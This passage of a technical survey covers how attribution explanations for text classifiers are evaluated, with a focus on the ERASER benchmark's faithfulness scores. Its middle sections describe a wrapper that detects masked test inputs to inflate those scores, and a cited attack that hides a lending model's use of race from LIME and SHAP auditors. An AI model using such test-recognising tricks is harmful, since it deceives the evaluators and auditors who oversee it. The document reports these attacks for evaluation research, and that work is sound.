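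Even a high correlation wouldn't have shown that the score favours explanations that help people, because ratings measure what people think of an explanation, and they may prefer one that helps them less. Hase and Bansal found no reliable link between ratings and correct predictions. The HotpotQA researchers also cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but performed significantly better with another.

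### Explanations of longer outputs

All the models in these highlighting studies predate 2022, and most of the tasks had two possible labels. The more recent studies that come closest to testing highlights on longer generated text used somewhat different aids.

*What's the Difference?* (2025) tested whether pointing out characteristic word patterns helps people find the differences between two groups of language model outputs, such as those from before and after a change to the prompt or model. Participants found the task significantly easier with the patterns, but the improvements in effort and confidence were not significant. Some still missed the main difference even when shown the patterns. The results are encouraging for a related tool but aren't evidence for saliency explanations, because the patterns compare outputs with each other and don't trace an output back to words in the input.

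The evidence on reasoning text is less encouraging. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people who couldn't check a model's answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's reasoning text, or with a summary of that text. Both the reasoning and the summary made people trust the answer more whether it was right or wrong, so they accepted more incorrect answers than people who saw only the answer.

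## The ERASER benchmark and how its scores were inflated

Researchers who develop attribution methods mostly compare them using calculated scores instead of user studies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) complained in *ERASER* that research groups used different datasets and metrics, which made it hard to compare methods or track progress. They created a shared benchmark, Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, inspired by GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that had driven rapid progress in general language models.

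### Seven datasets with human highlights

ERASER combines seven existing datasets in a common format. Each text comes with a correct label and a human rationale, the words or sentences that an annotator marked as evidence for that label.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or didn't significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
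| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Decide whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct | 303 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Judge how one sentence relates logically to another | 16 |

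Annotators agreed fairly well on what counts as evidence. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues calculated it. A bigger problem was that annotators often stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label. A method that highlighted other good evidence would lose points unfairly, so the researchers collected complete markings for at least some of the test texts in three datasets where the original markings had gaps.

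The plausibility scores compare a method's rationale with the human one. Suppose an annotator marked "The acting is great" in the film review, and a model selected "acting is great". The two rationales share three of the four words they cover between them, an overlap of 0.75. ERASER counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match, so this selection matches, but "great" alone would not, because its overlap is 0.25. A more lenient score counts individual words. "Great" then has a precision of 1, because the annotator also marked it, but a recall of 0.25, because the annotator marked four words. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.4.

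Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting some. For these, ERASER ranks the words by score, computes precision and recall at each cut-off, and reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The area is large if the words that people marked are near the top of the ranking.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER's two faithfulness scores come from running the model on altered versions of the text. If $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the rationale, $x\setminus r$ is the text without it, and $f$ is the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text, then

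$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(r)-f(x)$$

Higher is better for both. (DeYoung and colleagues subtract the other way round for sufficiency. The version here follows Hsia and colleagues, and all sufficiency figures below use it.)

In the film review, the model's confidence is 0.7 on the full text and 0.4 without "like" and "great". Suppose it is 0.6 on "like great" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Removing the two words lowers the confidence a lot, while keeping only those words lowers it slightly.

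Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. If either "like" or "great" alone would be enough for a confident positive label, a rationale containing only "great" has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model can still rely on "like" when "great" is removed. A rationale containing the whole review has a sufficiency of zero, which is a good score, even though the rationale explains nothing. Comprehensiveness doesn't penalise long rationales either, so a fair comparison needs rationales of similar length.

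DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to control length. One is to select as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

Here $|\mathcal B|$ is 5, the number of lengths, and $r_k$ contains the top tokens up to the $k$-th length. For a 100-word review, this means removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words. If the model's confidence falls by 0.06, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.42, the total is 1.2. The formula also counts a step with no words removed, so the average is 1.2 divided by 6, or 0.2. Sufficiency is averaged the same way.

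ERASER doesn't give these two scores to extract-then-classify models. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction and score them only for accuracy and plausibility, but that assumption is less safe than it looks because encoding is possible.

The table shows their results for four ways of scoring the words in film reviews, all using the same model. The faithfulness scores are averages over the five lengths.

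| Source of the word scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | −0.097 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | −0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | −0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | −0.330 |

Attention matched human highlights best. LIME did best on both faithfulness scores, but it matched the highlights barely better than random numbers did. Ranking the three methods by plausibility alone would have reversed their order on comprehensiveness.

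DeYoung and colleagues wrote that they didn't claim to have found the best metrics, and they called measuring faithfulness an open question. They suggested that their leaderboard was better seen as a "results board", and they released the test data publicly, in part because they thought the right metrics were still undecided.

### Evidence in favour of the scores

A real attribution method should at least get a better faithfulness score than random numbers. ERASER's results include this comparison for three methods on seven datasets. Average comprehensiveness was higher for the real method in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was attention on Evidence Inference, where the two values differed by 0.001. Sufficiency was less dependable. It was better for the real method in 14 comparisons and for random numbers in six, with one tie.

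Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this kind of check into a measure of the metrics themselves. They noticed that faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation is better, much as attribution methods disagree about words. For a metric $F$ they defined diagnosticity as

$$D(F)=P\bigl(u\succ_F v \,\big|\, u\succ v\bigr)$$

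Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$, given that $u$ is more faithful. A perfect metric would get 1. They propose judging metrics on both diagnosticity and computing time. The ERASER scores are quick to compute because testing one rationale takes two extra runs of the model, whereas comparing an explanation with leave-one-out takes one run per word.

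Later measurements of diagnosticity were less encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tested normalised versions of the two scores, which are rescaled so that different models can be compared. Average diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Ties may account for part of the shortfall, because a tie doesn't count as scoring the better explanation higher. Results also varied considerably by dataset, and the metrics ranked the attribution methods differently.

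These figures are consistent with the 20 out of 21 because ERASER averages scores over whole test sets, while diagnosticity counts individual pairs. A noisy score can be wrong about many single explanations and still show, over hundreds of texts, that one method is better than random. That would make comprehensiveness more useful to a researcher choosing a method than to someone deciding whether to trust the highlights on one review.

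*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) gives more support to automatic evaluation in general. It compared several groups of attribution methods on properties including faithfulness and agreement with human highlights. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, gradient-based methods did best across three tasks and three model architectures. Such consistency would be unlikely if the measurements were pure noise.

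But on ERASER, LIME did best, with the top comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of the seven datasets. The plain gradient led on both scores on the seventh, Evidence Inference. Part of LIME's advantage may come from the test itself, since LIME and both faithfulness scores rely on deleting words. Han and colleagues had found the same kind of advantage in experiments on tables of numbers.

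The scores are also not very informative when the model is weak. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where ERASER's models had F1 scores below 0.5, comprehensiveness was between −0.002 and 0.046 for every method. If a model has found little useful evidence in a text, removing part of the text won't lower its confidence much.

### The scores in recent papers

Researchers still use the two scores, often with a new name or a different sign. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's internal vectors into contributions from each input token. Hong and colleagues compared it with gradient and attention methods on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open language model. They masked the tokens each method ranked highest in prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and measured the change in the probability of the correct continuation. DePass had clearly higher comprehensiveness, but sufficiency hardly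 distinguished the methods. They attribute this partly to the test itself, since most methods keep the few tokens that matter.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replaced token embeddings with zeros and measured two scores modelled on ERASER's, disruption and recovery. Disruption is the probability that remains when the top tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability when only the top tokens are kept, so higher is better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their own method had the largest difference between the two scores on all three datasets.

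Their results for DePass are much worse than those Hong and colleagues reported. On the same collection of factual prompts, two simple attention baselines had lower disruption than DePass, at 5.3 and 6.6 against 9.2. On film reviews, DePass had a recovery of 69.7, while randomly chosen tokens had 85.9. The two papers used different models and ways of blanking out a token, and either difference could explain the reversal. In both papers, the authors' own method came first, so the choice of test deserves as much scrutiny as the scores.

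*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scores to models that generate text, including the closed model GPT-4o-Mini. The method selects sentences from the prompt, has the model answer again with only those sentences or with all the others, and measures how much of a chosen output sentence remains in the new answer. Comprehensiveness here is the amount that remains after the selected sentences are removed, so a lower value is better. Readers therefore need to check how each paper defines its scores before comparing them.

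### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise both ERASER scores without improving the explanations. Their method works because a neural network can learn to tell masked texts from ordinary ones.

They put a second model, the detector, in front of the original classifier. To train it, they ran an attribution method on every text in the training set and treated the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Each text provided three examples: the full text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale. The detector learned to identify which of these it had received and, for the two masked versions, which label the classifier had predicted for the full text. It therefore has to distinguish $2|\mathcal Y|+1$ cases in a task with $|\mathcal Y|$ labels, or five when there are two labels.

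The wrapped model combines the detector and the classifier. If the detector labels the input as a full text, the wrapped model returns the classifier's normal output. If the detector labels it as a rationale for "positive", the wrapped model returns a confidence of 1 in "positive". If the detector labels it as a text with such a rationale removed, the wrapped model returns a confidence of 0.

| Text received | Original confidence in "positive" | Confidence after wrapping |
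|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie. The acting is great." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "like great" | 0.6 | 1 |
| "I this movie. The acting is." | 0.4 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from −0.1 to 0.3. The review still gets the same label with the same confidence, and "like" and "great" are still the highlighted words.

These are the best scores possible for this review. Adding the two definitions makes the confidence on the full text cancel out:

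$$\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r)\bigr]+\bigl[f(r)-f(x)\bigr]=f(r)-f(x\setminus r)$$

Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the model gives the label probability 1 from the rationale alone and 0 without the rationale. The original model's sum was 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model's confidence on the full text is $c$, comprehensiveness can be at most $c$ and sufficiency at most $1-c$. A very confident model can therefore score high on comprehensiveness but barely above 0 on sufficiency, however good its explanations are.

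Jantsch and colleagues report essentially the same difference and call it the total score, while Rezaee and colleagues call theirs the faithfulness gap. Taking the difference cancels the confidence on the full text, but it does not protect against a wrapper, which controls both remaining terms.

### How far the scores rose

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets, using BERT for both the classifier and the detector. They tried attention, Integrated Gradients, LIME and random highlights, with a new detector for each combination of classifier and method. The table shows their published results for film reviews. The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 before and after wrapping in every case.

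| Highlights | Comprehensiveness: original | Wrapped | Sufficiency: original | Wrapped | Sum: original | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78. Random highlights, which contain no information about the classifier, scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for LIME without a wrapper. On BoolQ, the average sum rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and with LIME it reached 1.00, a perfect faithfulness score, even though the classifier was poor at the task, with an F1 score of only 58.4.

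The wrapped scores usually fell short of the maximum because the detector made mistakes. Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient method | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 78.6 | 77.5 | 88.9 | 78.6 |
| BoolQ | 91.8 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 92.2 |
| Movie Reviews | 93.3 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| MultiRC | 82.6 | 81.7 | 90.9 | 82.3 |
| FEVER | 93.1 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

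The detector must detect missing words and identify which label the classifier predicted, sometimes from a tenth of the text. With random highlights, that tenth may contain no useful evidence, which could explain the lower accuracy of 85.0% on film reviews. If a positive rationale is missing but the detector reports a missing negative one, the wrapped model returns a confidence of 1 in "positive" when it should return 0.

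Mistakes on full texts would matter more, because they could change the model's actual predictions. The detector recognised 99% of full texts on average, so most of its errors must have been on masked ones. The F1 score fell slightly in some cases, most on FEVER, from 90.7 to 89.2. The preprint claimed identical predictions and explanations, but the published version says the explanations are near-identical and the performance nearly unchanged, which fits the results better.

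Attention weights stay the same as long as the detector lets the full text through. But LIME and Integrated Gradients use altered inputs, so if someone ran them on the wrapped model as a whole, the detector might react to those inputs and change the explanation. A developer can avoid this by computing the highlights from the classifier inside the wrapper, but an outside auditor who can only submit texts might see different highlights.

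### A repeated row in the tables

The four scores for random highlights on film reviews, both original and wrapped, are identical to those on BoolQ. The repetition appears in both the preprint and the published paper. Other figures in the same paper show that these scores can't be right for film reviews.

The paper also reports the original classifier's average confidence on masked film reviews. It was 81.8% with the words highlighted by attention removed, 73% with those highlighted by Integrated Gradients removed and 61.3% with those highlighted by LIME removed. Adding each method's comprehensiveness to its figure gives the confidence on the full reviews. The result is about 99% for all three methods, as it should be, since the classifier and the reviews are the same. The confidence was 94.8% with randomly chosen words removed and 64.8% on those words alone. Random highlights should therefore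 have had a comprehensiveness of about 0.05 and a sufficiency of about −0.35, instead of the published 0.01 and −0.06.

The wrapped sufficiency of 0.12 is impossible for the same reason. The classifier was 99% confident on the full reviews, so sufficiency can't exceed 0.01. It was less confident on BoolQ, where 0.12 is possible. Someone most likely copied the BoolQ row into the results for film reviews.

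This affects the averages but not the main finding. Without the random row, the wrapper raises the average sum for film reviews from 0.21 to 0.79, close to the published rise from 0.14 to 0.78. Removing that row also shrinks the average gain in sufficiency from 0.05 to less than 0.01, so almost all of the wrapper's benefit on this dataset came from comprehensiveness. Three other datasets also support the claim about random highlights, whose comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on BoolQ, from 0.10 to 0.75 on MultiRC and from 0.04 to 0.91 on FEVER. Each of these wrapped scores is more than double the best unwrapped score for its dataset.

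The scores for attention and the gradient method are also identical on Evidence Inference and FEVER, both before and after wrapping, so at least one of those sets of scores is probably wrong too. The attention and LIME results on BoolQ, MultiRC and film reviews don't have this problem, and all show large gains in comprehensiveness.

### Comparing methods on one fixed model

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are not suitable as benchmarks. They cite Goodhart's law, as Schuff and colleagues had for the HotpotQA leaderboard. Hsia and colleagues argue that people are supposed to optimise a benchmark. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, led to real advances in computer vision. But if researchers can reach a near-perfect ERASER score without explaining anything better, competing for that score won't reliably produce better explanations.

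This is convincing when competitors submit a model together with its explanations, as on ERASER's leaderboard. The wrapped results for film reviews show how misleading such a ranking could be. By comprehensiveness, the original order was LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention. Wrapping reversed it, although the highlights were meant to be the same. The new order depends on how well each detector worked, not on which method describes the classifier better.

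But researchers often use the scores to find which of several attribution methods best explains one existing model, without changing the model to suit any method. DeYoung and colleagues did this with attention, gradients and LIME, and Hong and colleagues also made such a comparison. The wrapper experiment doesn't show that these rankings are wrong, because each wrapped result came from a different model with its own detector.

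It does reveal a weakness that also affects comparisons using a fixed model. Two models can give the same outputs on every complete text and still get very different scores. Even with one ordinary classifier, a method might score well because it found the words the classifier used, or only because the classifier handles the masked text badly.

Deleting the same number of words at random partly checks whether the drop in confidence comes from general damage to the text. Removing a random tenth of each film review lowered the classifier's confidence by about four percentage points, while removing the tenth highlighted by LIME lowered it by 38. General damage can't explain much of that gap, so it is reasonable evidence that LIME found words the classifier depended on. The check is incomplete because random deletion mostly removes unimportant words, and deleting certain words might disrupt a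 sentence far more than deleting others.

Sufficiency is harder to interpret than comprehensiveness. A review that has lost a tenth of its words still resembles a review, but that tenth alone is a list of fragments. The classifier was 64.8% confident on random fragments, and ordinary film reviews give no basis for deciding how confident it should have been. This may be partly why sufficiency distinguished real methods from random numbers less reliably than comprehensiveness did in ERASER's results.

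Holding the model fixed also doesn't prevent inflated scores if the model's supplier has an interest in the result. A company could train a detector on the highlights of its preferred method, build it into the model, and invite others to compare methods on that model. The detector would probably recognise texts masked by the preferred method best and raise its scores the most. Hsia and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

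A similar problem could arise without any intention to cheat. The thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* describes using faithfulness and two other diagnostic properties as extra signals during training. A model rewarded for losing confidence when its highlighted words are missing could learn either to rely on those words or to recognise masked text. BERT learned to recognise masked texts in three passes through the training data, so a model of that size could do the same, and the score alone wouldn't show which of the two it had learned.

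The inflated scores are accurate in one sense, because the wrapped model does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and comprehensiveness measures that drop. But they don't show how the model processes complete reviews. Researchers have tried to close that gap by retraining models on masked text, which changes what the deletion test measures. Hsia and colleagues note that their attack might also fail against a method whose masked texts look natural enough that the detector doesn't flag them.

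### Attacks on the explanations themselves

Several groups had already shown attacks that change the highlights while leaving the model's predictions largely unchanged. Hsia and colleagues instead raise the highlights' score without changing the highlights themselves.

The most similar technique is an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. Their wrapper also exploits the difference between real and altered inputs, but does so while LIME or SHAP is computing an explanation. For example, a lender's model might reject applicants because of their race. A wrapper that recognises the altered applications that LIME and SHAP generate can apply a harmless rule to them, perhaps one based on income, and use race only for real applicants. The explanation then ranks income first, and the reliance on race stays hidden.

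Other attacks target explanation methods that use the model's internals. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues showed that a developer can manipulate explanations based on attention, and Wang and colleagues showed the same for explanations based on gradients in language models. DeYoung and colleagues cite the attention result as a warning to be clear about what a rationale is meant to achieve.

| Attack | What changes | What stays the same | Who is misled |
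|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Pruthi and other colleagues | The explanation | The model's predictions, at least approximately | Someone inspecting the model's decisions |
| Hsia and colleagues | The faithfulness score | The predictions and the explanation, at least approximately | Someone comparing models or methods |

A manipulated explanation could lead an auditor to approve a discriminatory model. An inflated score does no such harm directly if the highlights were already accurate, but it can lead people to trust bad ones. Hsia and colleagues describe a worst case in which a developer invents an attribution method that conceals a model's biases, then uses their score-inflating technique to get excellent scores for that method.

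The lender's wrapper might not need that extra step. Suppose an auditor checks the explanation's comprehensiveness by deleting the applicant's income. The altered application goes to the harmless rule, which now lacks the one fact it depends on, so the rule's confidence may well fall. The explanation could then score high even though it names the wrong reason.

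## Attempts to repair scores based on deleted words

The wrapper reacts to missing words by design, but an ordinary classifier can do so without anyone intending it. When the film classifier's confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 without "like" and "great", the fall has two parts:

$$f(x)-f(x\setminus r)=\underbrace{f(x)-g(x\setminus r)}_{\text{lost evidence}}+\underbrace{g(x\setminus r)-f(x\setminus r)}_{\text{strangeness of the text}}$$

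Here $g$ is the confidence the classifier would have if it had learned to treat missing words as unknown. If $g$ is 0.6, lost evidence accounts for 0.1 of the fall and the odd text accounts for the other 0.2. An ordinary classifier has not learned $g$, so comprehensiveness measures only the total fall.

The second part can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in this way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

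Text models have the same problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on texts after replacing every word with a placeholder. The classifiers did worse than they would have by always picking the most common label, which is the sensible choice when the only information left is the text's length.

### Removing the evidence and retraining

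Hooker and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps.

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The researchers replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. They train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. They compare this accuracy with that of models trained on images with random pixels removed.

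Removing the parts of an image that a good ranking puts first should lower accuracy more than removing random parts. Because the new model was trained on damaged images, their strangeness should no longer affect its accuracy much.

Hooker and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the four informative features last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. But when they retrained it, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

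On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained, but with retraining they did no better than random rankings and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. Two variants of it, one that squares the values before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

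Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This test barely distinguished between the methods, and sufficiency had the same weakness on ERASER.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. The experiments required training 2,700 models, five on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR can also give a correct explanation a low score when other words in the data predict the label equally well. A new newsgroup classifier, trained without the message headers that LIME had highlighted, could learn to use the words about religion instead and be just as accurate. LIME's explanation would then score poorly, even though the original classifier did use the headers.

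### Recomputing the explanation after each round

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text and tries to correct for repeated evidence. Its example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the explanation ranks "great" first and the test masks it, a retrained model can still use "liked".

The recursive version masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, and then computes a new explanation from the retrained model to choose which words to mask next. If the model now uses "liked", a faithful method should rank it first, and the next round masks it. On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, the recursive test with a linear model's weights as the explanation matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR didn't.

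To summarise the results in one number, they compared the performance curve for an attribution method with the curve for random masking. Let $m$ be the share of words masked, $p(m)$ the performance when the method chooses them, and $b(m)$ the performance when chance does. The score is

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(m)-p(m)\,]\,dm}{\int_0^1 [\,b(m)-b(1)\,]\,dm}$$

A method scores 0% if it does no better than chance, and would score 100% if it immediately reduced performance to the level of a fully masked text.

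The table shows the scores, in percent, on three of the eight datasets. bAbI-3 consists of artificially generated reasoning questions. The researchers left attention out for RoBERTa because there is no single way to combine the model's many sets of attention weights.

| Method | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, RoBERTa | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, BiLSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
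| Attention | 29.8 | – | 36.5 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Plain gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method was best across all datasets and models. Integrated Gradients was worse than chance on SNLI with the BiLSTM but came first on the same data with RoBERTa. It came last on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, although the uncertainty there is large. With the BiLSTM, attention was among the best methods on every dataset except SST. Jain and Wallace had used the same BiLSTM design and datasets to argue that attention is not explanation.

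Retraining also lets the masking leak information about the labels. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies "bad" as a reason for negative labels, so the test masks it in negative reviews. Any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Performance can therefore rise even though the test has removed good evidence, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3 at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. If so, high scores are still meaningful, though low ones may result from the leak.

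A more basic objection, from Hsia and colleagues, is that the retrained model is no longer the one anyone wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues had anticipated this and replied that if removing some inputs lowers the accuracy even of a retrained model, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. This is plausible, but the drop in accuracy reflects what a model of that design can learn from the data, and the original model may have missed something that the retrained one learned. The 2021 paper accepts the limitation and describes recursive ROAR as a test of an architecture, not of one trained model. That may be enough for a researcher choosing a saliency method for future classifiers, but not for someone who wants to know why a particular classifier rejected an application.

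### Training one model to accept masks

A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the original model on masked text from the start, as Hase, Xie and Bansal suggested in 2021. According to Hsia and colleagues, Hase's team added randomly masked copies of each training text to the training set so that masked inputs would no longer be out of distribution.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the idea to any number of missing words. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the words. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, because anyone can test an explanation on the same model that makes the decisions, without retraining it.

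This training gives a missing word a definite meaning. The choice of hidden words is random and doesn't depend on what they are, so the best prediction the model can learn is the probability of the label given the visible words $x_S$:

$$g(x_S)=P(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{\tilde x}P(y\mid x_S,\tilde x)\,P(\tilde x\mid x_S)$$

The sum runs over all the words $\tilde x$ that could fill the gaps, weighted by how likely they are. This is the $g$ from the start of the section, at least for a model that learns its task perfectly. Context can therefore make up for a missing word, as when the rest of the film review suggests "like" or "love" for the gap. Removing "like" may then lower the model's confidence only slightly, even if the model used the word in the full review.

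*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar average for language models trained without masking. It scores a word in a prompt by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability over every possible replacement for that word. This keeps the original model, but the average covers the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of entries. The procedure is also an attribution method, so its scores would need testing like any other method's.

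Random masks differ from the masks an explanation produces. A 100-word review has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten words, so the model has almost certainly never seen the exact set that an attribution method picks. Madsen and colleagues therefore recorded the model's internal activity on randomly masked texts and used a statistical test to check whether its activity on texts masked according to an explanation looked unusual by comparison. This test can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

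Only the models with masked training passed consistently. An ordinary model also passed on BoolQ, perhaps because training on that small dataset hadn't erased what RoBERTa learns about the placeholder in its initial training. The test was also apparently wrong at least once, when it flagged fully masked bAbI-2 texts even though the model's performance on them was fine.

Across 16 datasets, the masked training didn't lower accuracy on intact texts. It took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs with the larger version of RoBERTa didn't converge on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. The researchers then ran the recursive test without its retraining step. The table compares the resulting scores, in percent, with those from recursive ROAR. "Signed" versions distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, while "unsigned" versions rank words only by the size of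 their effect.

| Method | SST-2, recursive ROAR | SST-2, masked training | bAbI-2, recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | – | 54.9 | – | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | – | −12.2 | – | 65.7 |
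| Integrated Gradients, signed | – | 105.6 | – | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | – | 171.3 | – | 136.0 |
| Beam search | – | 187.3 | – | 139.2 |

The three methods scored with both tests ranked in the same order on SST-2. Integrated Gradients moved from last to first on bAbI-2, though the intervals in the last column overlap. The two tests also used different models, so the change can't be attributed to the repair alone.

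Some scores exceed 100% because deleting the words a signed method ranks highest can hurt the model's performance more than hiding the whole text. In "The acting is great but the plot is dull", a signed method explaining a positive label removes "great" first and keeps "dull", which pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful, but much of their lead on SST-2 comes from the sign. Leave-one-out scored 171.3% with the sign and 54.9% without it. On bAbI-2, the unsigned version only matched the plain gradient. Beam search also has an advantage because it looks for the order of removal that scores best on this same test. Its first place therefore shows that the search works, but isn't independent evidence that the explanation is better.

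Masked training answers the objection that the scores test the wrong model only if the developer deploys the mask-trained model. Applying it to a finished classifier changes the classifier. It also suits models like RoBERTa, which are already trained with a placeholder for missing words, better than models that generate text one word at a time. Madsen and colleagues left the latter to future work.

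### Whether masked training would stop the wrapper

Hsia and colleagues didn't test their wrapper against masked training. If an auditor required developers to train on randomly masked text and then checked the model's accuracy on such text, the original wrapper would probably fail, because its detector would mistake many randomly masked texts for the ones used in scoring and report extreme confidence on them.

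A wrapper built for random highlights could not be made to work, because no detector could tell a random tenth of the words removed to score an explanation from a random tenth removed in training. The wrapper would have to report false confidence on both or on neither. The accuracy check would expose it if it did so on both, so it would have to do so on neither, and random highlights would lose their inflated comprehensiveness.

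A wrapper built for LIME might still pass the accuracy check. The developer could also train the detector to recognize randomly masked text and have the model make its normal prediction on it. A review without its LIME rationale has lost most of its strongest words, while random masking usually leaves some of them in place. If the detector learned this difference, the model could still drop its confidence to zero on the texts used for scoring. This would hardly affect the accuracy check, because random masking rarely produces such texts.

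The statistical check might reveal the detector's unusual activity, but only if the developer lets the auditor see inside the detector. The auditor could instead train a new model without the wrapper on masked text but, as with ROAR, would then be testing a different model from the one in use. Masked training therefore protects better against accidental distortions in an honest model than against someone who wants a high score.

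### The best and worst scores a model permits

Comparing two models raises a separate difficulty, because the same comprehensiveness can be excellent for one and poor for another. In 2025, Edin and colleagues proposed normalising such scores by the best and worst values that a given model permits:

$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

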